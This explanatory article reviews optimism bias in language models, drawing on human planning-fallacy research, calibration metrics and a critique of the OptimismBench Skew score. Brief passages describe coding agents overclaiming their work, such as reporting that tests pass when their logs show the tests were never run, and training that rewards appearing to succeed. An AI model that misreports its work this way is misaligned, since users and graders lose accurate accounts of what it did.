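# Optimism bias in language models' forecasts and self-assessments

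## What optimism bias is and how it is measured

Optimism bias is the tendency to give good outcomes a higher probability, or bad outcomes a lower one, than the evidence supports. Psychologists have studied it in people since the late 1970s, often by asking students about their futures and their coursework. Large language models learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in a body of mostly human writing. If people write hopefully about their own prospects, models trained on that writing might produce hopeful estimates too.

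In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents (language models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor or a command line) to estimate the chance that finished solutions to 100 programming tasks were correct. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but 35% of the solutions worked. The result shows that the model overestimated success on those tasks, but not whether human text is the reason, since an estimate can be too high for reasons unrelated to hope. Psychologists faced the same problem when studying people, so their terms and disagreements are a good place to begin.

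### Optimism, overconfidence and the planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the best-known special case of optimism bias. It means underestimating the time, cost or risk of one's own task despite knowing that similar tasks overran. The definition covers an academic who takes a full briefcase home every Friday, has never got past the second item in it, and still expects to finish this weekend, but not a first-time builder who guesses low from inexperience. It is hard to apply to a language model that starts each conversation afresh, because the model has no memory of its own late projects unless someone provides the record.

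Overconfidence is a wider term than optimism bias. Psychologists use it for three errors: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. These errors can occur separately. For example, a student might expect to score 60 on a hard exam and expect the class to average 70, but her score and the class average both turn out to be 50. She overestimated her own performance but underrated herself relative to the class. If she was also 95% sure that she would score between 58 and 62, she was too certain as well. She would also have been too certain if she had been 95% sure of scoring between 38 and 42, even though that forecast was pessimistic.

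Research on language models mostly uses a single number, overconfidence, which is the average stated probability of success or correctness minus the actual rate. Kaddour and colleagues define it as the mean estimate minus the base rate, the share of similar cases that turn out a given way. Overconfidence need not favour good outcomes. A forecaster who is 95% sure that each of a series of peace talks will fail, when 70% of them do, is pessimistic and overconfident by 25 points. A forecaster can also be optimistic and underconfident. Someone who gives start-up companies a 30% chance of surviving when 10% do is optimistic about start-ups, but is in effect predicting failure with 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time.

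A programming task can't distinguish the two ideas, because success is both the good outcome and the one the question asks about. A figure like 73% against 35% could therefore reflect optimism, a general habit of stating high numbers, or acquiescence bias, which means giving too much credence to whichever outcome or answer the question names, good or bad. Asking about both success and failure can separate some of these explanations. An optimistic model gives too high a probability to "the patch will work" and too low a probability to "the patch will fail". Under acquiescence bias, both probabilities are too high and add up to more than 100%.

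### The evidence from people

The modern study of optimism bias goes back to *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Weinstein, 1980), in which 258 college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. The good events included owning a home and living past 80, and the bad ones included lung cancer and a heart attack before 40. On average, the students rated their own chances as higher than their classmates' for the good events and lower for the bad ones. Any one student might have been right, but the students as a whole were too optimistic, because accurate comparisons would have balanced out across the group.

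This design compares people with one another without recording their actual outcomes. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared predictions with outcomes. In the first of their five studies, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. On average, they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, though the second figure excludes four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. Only 29.7% submitted by their own best estimate. The interviewer also asked when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those dates averaged 48.6 days away, and fewer than half the students met them.

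Still, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A forecaster can be very inaccurate on average and still rank cases in roughly the right order, and this distinction is important when the forecaster is a language model.

The second study is the most similar to the work on coding agents because it asked for probabilities. In it, 104 students each described one school project and one private task that they meant to finish within a week, predicted when they would finish, and said how sure they were of finishing by then. For school projects, they were 74.1% certain on average and finished 37.1% by the predicted time. For private tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, the figures were 69.9% and 42.5%. The similarity between the school-project figures and GPT-5.2-Codex's 73% and 35% is a coincidence, since the tasks have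 nothing in common. Students who knew that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results were just as optimistic as the others, which is evidence against the idea that people predict early dates only to make a good impression.

Kahneman and Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, proposed an explanation for why experience does not correct it, based on two ways of predicting. As Buehler and colleagues summarise it, a person can work out step by step how the current task will go, or treat it as one of a set and ask how long the others took. These are now usually called the inside view and the outside view. The inside view tends to underestimate completion times because plans include the necessary steps but seldom the unforeseen interruptions. Friesdorf (2019), in a doctoral thesis on the planning fallacy, gives the use of past completion times as an example of the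 outside view. Reference class forecasting also uses the outside view, starting a project's forecast from the record of similar projects.

Students thinking aloud in the third study took the inside view almost exclusively. Plans for the project made up 71% of their thoughts, possible obstacles 3%, and past projects, good or bad, 7%. When the researchers asked directly about a past project that had run late, most students could recall one. Independent raters judged the students' explanations for these delays to be more temporary and more specific to that project than their explanations for a friend's lateness. Explaining delays this way could keep people from learning from them.

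In the fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer logged when they finished. The control group predicted they would finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, but this hardly helped. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group recalled the same thing, worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed that pattern, and wrote a plausible story in which they finished on that date. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60.0% finished by their predicted time, compared with 29.3% of the control group.

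The errors in the third group cancelled out in the average, but the typical error did not shrink. It was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 days in the control group. The longer exercise had made enough people too pessimistic to offset those who were still too optimistic. The students' past experience was also an imperfect guide. They remembered finishing tasks about one day before their deadlines, but most finished the tutorial earlier than that, so predictions based only on that figure would have been too pessimistic. The accuracy of the outside view depends on how good the record of past tasks is and how closely those tasks resemble the new one.

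In the last study, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 new students, the observers, to predict when students in the fourth study's control group would finish their tasks. Three observers were matched to each student. Every observer saw the deadline and the student's own prediction, along with the student's written plans, past completion times, or both. The students had predicted 5.5 days and the observers predicted 8.5, but the tasks took 6.8. The observers were too pessimistic and no more accurate than the students. While making their predictions, 48.0% of the observers mentioned the student's history, compared with 2.4% of the students themselves. Even observers who saw only the plans predicted 8.0 days, so access to past completion times cannot fully explain the observers' longer predictions. Buehler and colleagues suggest that people judging someone else's forecast test whether it is credible,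 while people making a forecast are busy planning the work.

This gap between oneself and others is the most distinctive feature of the human bias. Researchers could test for it in language models by asking a model how likely its own solution to a task is to succeed, and how likely another model's solution is. High estimates for both would look more like a general tendency to approve of solutions than like the planning fallacy.

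### Is it optimism or arithmetic?

The finding that students miss dates they set themselves is hard to explain without optimism bias. The comparative result is weaker evidence. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Harris and Hahn, 2011), which shares its title with Weinstein's paper, showed that people with no bias can produce the pattern that psychologists read as optimism.

The argument is easiest to follow with people who cannot be biased because they know the future. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, work it through for lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK will get. The usual questionnaire asks for a number from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Out of 100 people who know their fate, six circle +3. The other 94 have no risk, compared with an average of 6%, and circle −1, a little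 less likely. The average answer is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

which a researcher would report as optimism, though nobody has made a mistake. For the answers to balance, the six would have to circle a number almost 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, and the scale stops at 3.

Sampling can add to this effect, because a modest sample is more likely to contain too few of the rare cases than too many. With five future patients in the hundred instead of six, the average falls to −0.80. A third mechanism applies to people who, like real people, do not know whether they will get the disease. They tend to overestimate how common a rare disease is. Most of them then find no warning sign in themselves and reasonably conclude that their own risk is below the average they have in mind, which lowers the group's answers further.

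This explanation depends on the events being rare. Unlike a theory of wishful thinking, it predicts that people will seem pessimistic about rare good events, such as becoming famous, because most will rightly say that they are less likely than average to experience them. Harris and colleagues tested this on 102 women students at Cardiff University with 40 events, most taken or adapted from Weinstein's list, but with rarer good events (living past 90 instead of 80, for instance). On a scale from −5 to +5, the students rated themselves less likely than average to experience the bad events (a mean of −0.32), as in the classic finding, but also the good ones (−0.46), which contradicts it. The events' perceived frequency accounted for 58.4% of the variation in answers across events, and their desirability added nothing by itself. In two further experiments with a £5 note at stake, people did not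 think a losing draw less likely for themselves than for another player, and in one they thought it more likely.

Other research finds that an event's desirability affects how people compare their chances with others', even after accounting for how common the event is. In *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, Kruger and Burrus (2004) asked 50 students at the University of Illinois about 28 events, half good and half bad, half common and half rare. The students thought common events were more likely to happen to them than to the average person, and rare events less likely, whether the events were good or bad. The researchers' explanation is psychological. They argue that people consider their own chances and forget that the average person shares them. But desirability still had an effect, with a size of 0.14 against 0.68 for rarity, on a measure that runs from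 0 to 1. The amount of optimism found also depended rather heavily on how the researchers asked. When students rated their own chances and the average person's separately, and the researchers calculated the difference, the effect of desirability rose to 0.45 and that of rarity fell to 0.35.

Two years after the critique, Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, including Weinstein, defended the older research in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They argue that the criticisms apply mainly to optimism measured by comparing a group's answers with the group's own average, and that even there the criticisms are less serious than they seem. The criticisms apply less to absolute optimism, which means an estimate that is too favorable compared with an objective standard. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members*, a later study of optimism about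 other people, gives the example of overrating one's chance in a lottery whose odds are known.

The defenders seem to be right on this narrower point, because the thesis students estimated dates, which aren't confined to a scale from −3 to +3. Most tests of language models are also absolute. The experimenter knows whether the code ran or the event occurred, and compares the estimate with that outcome. This avoids the problems of the questionnaire scale, but not the problem with rare events.

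### The hard-easy effect

If a task has a true chance of success of 10%, an estimate can be at most 10 points too low but up to 90 points too high. If a forecaster's estimates scatter widely, their average will therefore lie above 10%. At a true chance of 90%, the average will lie below 90% for the same reason. Harris and colleagues describe this as regression towards the midpoint of the scale, in which random error leads people to overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones, even when they have no preference for either outcome.

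Random guessing can make a forecaster look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Suppose a forecaster states the true chance of success half the time and otherwise picks a random number between 0 and 100%, which averages 50%. On hard tasks, where the true chance is 20%, its average estimate is 35%. On easy tasks, where the true chance is 80%, its average estimate is 65%. Anyone who tested it only on the hard tasks would report overconfidence of 15 points and might attribute this to an optimistic disposition rather than to the random guesses.

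Researchers tend to test self-assessment on hard benchmarks, because easy ones no longer distinguish good models from each other. But on hard tasks, noise alone produces an overestimate. Researchers can separate optimism from noise by also including tasks that the model nearly always completes. An optimistic model should overestimate its success rate on these too, as far as the 100% ceiling allows, while one whose forecasts are merely noisy should underestimate it.

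Noise of this sort pulls estimates towards 50% but never past it, so it cannot by itself explain an average estimate of 73% where the true rate is 35%. The excess could come from wishful thinking, but it could also arise because a forecaster cannot tell how hard a task is and falls back on the success rate it expects of tasks in general. If most tasks it learned about were easy ones with an 80% success rate, its estimates on a hard benchmark will then drift towards 80%.

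### Four measures and one example

The gap between the average estimate and the actual rate is only one way to grade a set of probabilities. An example can illustrate the others. A model states a probability of success for each of ten tasks, then attempts them all and succeeds at four.

If a model assigns a probability of 80% to every forecast and 40% of them come true, its overconfidence is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points. If it had assigned 40% every time, its overconfidence would be zero and it would be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, 70% of the events that a calibrated model rates as 70% likely happen.

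Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures departures from this. The experimenter sorts the estimates into groups of similar size (all those between 70% and 80%, say), takes the distance between average estimate and actual success rate in each group, and averages the distances, weighting each group by its share of the tasks:

ECE = Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |average estimate − success rate|

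Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute values of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it ignores their direction. An ECE of 0.40 may come from estimates that are 40 points too high or 40 points too low, so identifying optimism also requires the signed gap. The signed gap can be zero even when the estimates are wrong, because overestimates on some tasks can cancel underestimates on others.

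The Brier score measures the error on each task separately, then averages across tasks. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. For the model that always estimated 80%, each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.40. For the model that always estimated 40%, the score is (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A failure adds four times as much when the estimate was 80% as when it was 40%.

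The 40% model's estimates are right on average, but they don't help anyone decide which of the ten solutions to trust. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the two models so far, each gives every task the same estimate, so every pair is a tie and both models score 0.5.

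Now add a model that says 90% for each of the four successes and 70% for each of the six failures.

| Stated probability of success | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% for successes, 70% for failures | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 |

The newcomer has the worst calibration error but is the only one worth consulting. Anyone who knew how its ratings matched its results could accept everything it rates above 80% and never be wrong. The thesis students' predictions were somewhat similar, weeks too early on average but fairly good at showing who would finish first. Overestimates of this kind are easy to correct because a fixed adjustment lowers the numbers without changing their order, but no such adjustment can help a model that rates its failures as highly as its successes.

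### Where a model's probabilities come from

Researchers can get two kinds of probability from a language model. The first is the probability the model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. With a multiple-choice question, for example, an experimenter can read off the probability of "B". The second is a stated probability, which the model writes out when asked, as in "I am 90% sure". A stated probability is itself generated text and may not match the internal one. Most studies of agents rely on stated probabilities because users of commercial systems usually see only those, and because no single token's probability represents success on a task with many steps.

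The stage of training at which a tendency appears also helps identify its cause. A base model has been trained only to predict the next piece of text. Post-training is everything after that, including training to act as an assistant and learning from human preferences and from rewards for completed tasks. If a base model already shows the tendency, the likely source is the text it learned from. A tendency that first appears after post-training needs another explanation, or at least an additional one.

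Agents' reports on finished work often contain no probability, so they cannot be scored with a Brier score or calibration error. Instead, the experimenter has to compare each claim in the report with the agent's log. An agent is overclaiming if it reports work or a level of completion that its own log contradicts, such as writing that all tests pass when the log shows that it never ran them.

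## How optimism in human writing could reach a model

According to one argument, language models inherit optimism from people, who overestimate their own chances and write more about what worked than about what didn't. Their writing therefore overstates how often things succeed. A base model is trained only on writing, so it learns how often things appear there. Its estimate of a project's chance of success will then be too high unless post-training corrects it.

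The argument relies on two separate faults in human writing, hopeful forecasting and selective reporting. If the thesis students had posted their predicted finish dates online, a model could have learned from dates that most of them missed. Selective reporting doesn't require anyone to be optimistic. The founder of a failed company may understand exactly why it failed and still have no reason to write about it.

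### A worked example

Suppose 100 ventures start and 20 succeed. Each failure leaves one written account and each success leaves five. There would then be 100 accounts of success and 80 of failure, so about 56% of the accounts would describe success. Anyone who treated them as a fair sample would put the chance of success at 56% instead of 20%, even if every account were true.

More generally, if the true chance of success is p and people write about a success k times as often as a failure, then

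share of accounts describing success = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

When k is 5, a true 2% chance of success becomes an estimate of 9%, and a true 80% chance becomes an estimate of 95%. The estimates are too high for both easy and hard ventures, whereas random noise would make a forecaster underestimate the chances of the easy ones.

The 56% is a frequency in stories, so a base model that had learned it would write a happy ending 56% of the time when given the opening of an article about a new company. If a user asks for a percentage instead, the model may give a different number, because it can draw on text in which people state percentages, where "four out of five ventures fail" may be a common sentence. The example therefore applies more directly to a model's internal probabilities than to its stated ones.

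### Writing that leans towards success

Some of the best measurements of optimism in human writing come from science, because in a few fields outsiders can see everything that researchers tried. Drug companies seeking approval in the United States must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on four newer antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published with their disappointing results, six were not published, and two were pooled in a single paper that led with a positive finding. As a result, 16 of the 23 published papers (70%) were favourable, although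 the FDA had judged only half the trials positive.

Reporting was more biased for the older drugs. Only 11% of their negative trials were published as negative, while nearly all their positive trials were published as positive. A positive trial was therefore about nine times as likely as a negative one to be published accurately, compared with about twice as likely for the newer drugs. The invented factor of five in the worked example falls between these two ratios.

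*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Some of that gap could arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. Across 20 disciplines, *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* found full or partial support for the hypothesis in 84% of 2,434 papers. The share was lower in sports science, where *The Uptake of Preregistration* found support for the hypothesis in 55.5% of the articles that stated one.

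A positive result can be bad news, as when a study finds that a chemical causes cancer. A model that learned from this literature might expect any effect someone asks about to be real, which is closer to acquiescence bias than to optimism.

The broadest evidence concerns single words. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, paid native speakers of ten languages to rate common words from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), and collected about five million ratings. In all 24 collections of text, which included books, news, tweets, song lyrics and film subtitles, the median word scored above the neutral 5. Rare words were about as positive as common ones. The researchers warn that this does not make every text positive. For example, "The launch was not a success" contains a positive word but reports a failure. Word ratings are also not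 estimates of probability. The differences in positivity between languages don't seem to carry over to models, because Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found that models' estimates do not follow them.

Published code probably over-represents success as well, though solid figures are hard to find. Programmers usually publish code once it runs, and delete or overwrite the attempts that failed. Training mostly on finished programs gives a model relatively few examples of plausible functions that turned out to be wrong, which it would need to judge its own drafts. Public repositories do contain abandoned projects, but often without a note saying that the programmer gave up.

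Published plans are one source of optimistic forecasts. A city announces when a railway will open, and dozens of articles repeat the date. If the line opens three years late, some later articles will leave out the original date. The training text then contains both the plan and the outcome but not always a comparison of the two, which makes it a poor source for learning how long railways take to build.

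### Writing that leans the other way

Much writing is about things going wrong. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which news text mentions far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. People who learn about risk from the media seem to pick up this skew. *CogBias* (2026) cites research in which people overestimated memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides. Engineers publish post-mortems of failed systems, programmers fill forums with code that won't run, and people complain about late building work. A model can also learn from the large literature on the planning fallacy as easily as from optimistic plans.

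Linguists call the general pattern reporting bias, meaning that people tend to leave out the obvious. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that speakers take ordinary facts for granted and discuss unusual events at length. This complicates the worked example by suggesting that the factor k depends on which outcome is rare. A start-up's success is news because most start-ups fail, and a plane crash is news because nearly all flights land safely. A model that inherited only this preference for the unusual would overestimate the chance of unlikely successes and underestimate the chance of likely ones. Random noise produces the same pattern, which does not depend on whether the outcome is good.

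Nobody seems to have measured whether optimistic or pessimistic text predominates in human writing overall. The balance probably differs by subject, with company announcements leaning optimistic and crime reporting leaning pessimistic. If models inherit the slant of human writing, their errors should therefore follow the slant on each subject rather than being uniformly optimistic.

### Do models learn the slant?

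Colour is a convenient test of whether models inherit biases from text, because researchers can check the colours of objects. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, recorded the colours that people associate with 521 common objects. The language models' colour judgements matched the inaccurate mix of colours in text better than they matched the human answers. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger models, including GPT-3, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Models therefore don't always inherit the biases in their text, and a model that has read enough can work out facts that most writers leave unsaid.

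In a more recent example, *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used the OLMo models, whose entire training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens, then asked two models which item in each pair was more popular. The resulting rankings had an average correlation with the counts of 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one.

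Frequency in text is a good guide to popularity, because being famous and being written about are nearly the same thing. Wikipedia page views also correlated with the counts (0.76). Among the most obscure entries, though, the correlation with the counts was only 0.10 for page views but 0.31 for the larger model's rankings, which suggests that the model was relying on how often it had seen a name. These results don't show whether models use the same shortcut for success rates, where frequency in text is a much worse guide.

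### Tracing an estimate to its source

No published study appears to have traced a model's forecast of success or failure to its training text. In the closest work, *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had models answer factual questions and state the probability that each answer was right. For each question, they then searched the training text for ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the number given. They estimated each document's influence by comparing the direction in which training on it would push the model with the direction that would make the model's response more likely.

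In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, documents on the question's topic were more influential than documents about confidence in 78 comparisons for every 100 that went the other way. Some of the confidence documents had nothing to do with the question. In two smaller models, the topic documents were more influential more often, by 142 and 116 to 100. A "90%" from the larger model might therefore partly reflect how people write about confidence in general. But the method finds documents by shared words, so it can miss relevant ones, and it doesn't show whether the influential documents raised or lowered the stated probability.

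*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Kauk asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The median was 10%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the equivalent range was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published estimates, and 18% of their explanations did mention surveys, experts or forecasters. But repetition doesn't easily explain why more expensive models gave higher figures. Since nobody knows the true risk, the answers also can't be judged optimistic or pessimistic. They do suggest that where people have published numbers, a model may give something close to them, however optimistic or pessimistic the surrounding stories are.

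Researchers could settle whether a model's optimism comes from its training text by changing the text and seeing whether the model's estimates change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for a different trait. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score, a measure of unwanted behaviour, from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect survived post-training. To test optimism, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with extra accounts of failed projects, and compare their forecasts.

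### Text about older AI

Writing about AI could make a model underestimate itself. Everything written before the model's training describes its predecessors, and much of it describes systems that were bad at arithmetic or invented references. A model that judged its own abilities from this text would rate them too low, especially those that had improved recently. This would counteract any optimism it had picked up from people writing about themselves, so its self-assessments could be accurate on average only because the two errors cancel out.

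Some evidence suggests that models answer questions about themselves from general ideas about AI. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. On its measure of accuracy, a model's answers about itself scored 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35 when used to predict that same model. The questions were about behaviour, not ability, and the general ideas weren't especially modest. Models gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, which looks a little like the human habit of expecting better of oneself than of others.

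Training a model on text that expresses incapability can make it act less capable. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from someone who believes they are incapable. On factual questions they had answered correctly, these models became about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" as models trained on reactions from someone who feels capable. In a related test that presented reactions as the thoughts of another person, Sam, most of the shift in the models' answers to a questionnaire about beliefs remained, so the text doesn't have to be about the model to affect it.

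Old writing about AI could lower a model's self-estimates this way, but a few hundred concentrated examples at the end of training are very different from remarks scattered through trillions of words. No one appears to have varied the age of the writing about AI in a training set and measured the effect on self-estimates. If the effect exists in ordinary models, other influences seem to outweigh it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested stayed overconfident about its own success even after repeated failures.

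### Four explanations and their predictions

Inherited human bias is one of at least four possible reasons why the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident. The others don't depend on what people write about success.

Post-training may reward confidence, because people comparing two answers may prefer the one that sounds sure, and reward models trained to predict those preferences can score confident answers higher. This would make a model too certain in general, including when it predicts failure.

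A model may also be bad at distinguishing its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. If so, it may apply its estimated success rate for tasks in general to every solution, and that rate is too high for a hard benchmark.

The remaining possibility is that training rewards the appearance of success. An agent might earn a reward when a grader accepts its work. If the grader can't check everything, saying that the work is complete helps the agent earn the reward whether or not the claim is true, so training will reinforce making it.

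| Explanation | Base model | Stated probability of failure | Where success estimates are most inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited human bias | Already overestimates success | Too low | Subjects where writing favours success, whoever does the task |
| Post-training that rewards confidence | Much smaller overestimate | Too high when the model expects failure, too low when it expects success | Wherever the model leans towards success, with similar excess certainty on factual questions |
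| Poor self-knowledge | Much the same as after post-training | Too low on hard tasks, too high on easy ones | Hard tasks, with AUROC near 0.5 |
| Rewards for appearing to succeed | Much smaller overestimate | Too low for the model's own work | The model's own finished work, especially in reports to a user or grader |

Several of these could be true of one model, and the base-model test has a confound. Recent web text includes a lot of writing by AI assistants, so a new base model could learn their confidence and appear to have learned it from human writing. Base models trained before assistants became common are better evidence.

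Discrimination, or how well a model's estimates separate its successes from its failures, can help identify poor self-knowledge. The other three explanations can raise every estimate and still leave successes rated above failures. The planning fallacy and rewards for appearing to succeed would both make a model rate its own work too highly, but timing can help tell them apart. People show the planning fallacy before they start, while they are imagining how the work will go. A model that learned to please a grader should overestimate most once it has something to hand in.

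## Do models rate good outcomes as too likely?

The cleanest test of optimism bias changes whether an outcome is welcome and keeps everything else about the forecast the same. This is seldom possible with real events, because good and bad outcomes also differ in how common they are and how much people write about them. Researchers therefore use invented scenarios, urns and slot machines, where they can vary only the wording of a question, the stakes or the direction of new evidence. The largest of these studies reports optimism in nearly every model it tested, but its score mostly measures something other than optimism.

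### OptimismBench

For OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about studying, work, business, everyday life, health habits and public policy. They aimed for uncertain cases, where a reasonable estimate could fall anywhere from 20% to 80%. One scenario describes a student who has attended most classes before a final exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. A model estimates the probability that the student passes and, in a separate reading of the same text, the probability that the student does not pass. Most models answered each question ten times.

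A consistent model's two answers add up to 100. To score departures from this, Cho and Koshiyama compare the stated probability of success with the one that the failure question implies:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

A model counts as optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. By this rule, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The exceptions were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), although Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. None of these scores is likely to be due to chance. In a check on four models, changing the sampling temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are) moved Skew by less than a point.

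In another 15 items, the text determined the probability, for example by saying that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants. Every model gave the right figure, and Skew disappeared. Skew therefore arises only when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

### What Skew measures

Removing the brackets from the formula gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Swapping success and failure now leaves the Skew unchanged. A model has a Skew of +15 whether it gives success 70% and failure 45% or the reverse, even though in the second case it rates failure as more likely. A positive Skew means only that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which is characteristic of acquiescence bias.

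Skew can also miss optimism completely. Suppose half of all ventures of some kind succeed, and a model gives each one an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure. The model overestimates the chance of success by 30 percentage points, but its answers add up to 100% and its Skew is zero.

Cho and Koshiyama introduce their method with a model that rates a start-up's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The benchmark counts these ratings as pessimistic because their Skew is 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, although most readers would call the model hopeful.

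For six models, Cho and Koshiyama also report the average answer to each question, from a smaller run with five repetitions. The last column below, calculated here from their figures, averages the stated probability of the good outcome with the probability implied by the answer to the other question. If acquiescence bias adds the same number of points to both answers, the additions cancel.

| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Skew | Good outcome, both questions combined |
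|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest Skew of the six models because it gives high numbers to good and bad outcomes alike, about 57% and 56% respectively. Cho and Koshiyama call this compound overclaim. They use the term classical optimism only for a model that averages above 50% on good outcomes and below 50% on bad ones, and none of the six does. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 average below 50% on good outcomes and above 50% on bad ones. The paper defines this as pessimism, yet lists both models as optimistic in its main results.

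Most of the differences between models disappear when the two questions are combined. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by almost 21 points on Skew but by fewer than 4 points in how likely they rate good outcomes. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have opposite labels but rate good outcomes as about equally likely.

The combined figures don't show whether any of the models is too optimistic, because nobody knows how often these invented students pass. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and judges risks almost accurately, but their conclusion assumes 50% is the right answer to both kinds of question. If good outcomes in such situations happen 40% of the time, a model that gives them a 47% chance is too optimistic.

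### The same pattern with nothing at stake

If Skew reflected a preference for good news, it should vanish when neither answer is good news. Li, He and Li (2026) tested paired questions of this kind in *Beyond Calibration*, though they were not studying optimism. They used 160 items, such as pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For each possible label, they asked for the probability that it applied and, separately, the probability that it did not.

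The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B wrote out pairs of probabilities that added up to 105.4% on average. Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, had the same excess. On OptimismBench's scale, both would have a Skew of +5.4 and count as optimistic, slightly more so than Gemini Flash 3. When Li and colleagues instead read Qwen's internal probabilities for the words "yes" and "no", the pairs fell 26.4 points short of 100%, so the sign of the score depended on how the researchers obtained the probabilities.

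Exactly one of the three labels applied to each item, so Li and colleagues also knew what the probabilities should average. Qwen's written probabilities averaged 0.9 points too high for plain statements and 4.6 points too high for statements containing "not". In OptimismBench, the bad outcome is typically the good one with "not" added. If the models tested there have a similar bias, the wording inflates their estimates for bad outcomes, and the combined figures in the table make them look about two points less optimistic than they are. Testing pairs in which the good outcome contains "not", such as a patient who does not relapse, would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of whether the outcome is good or bad.

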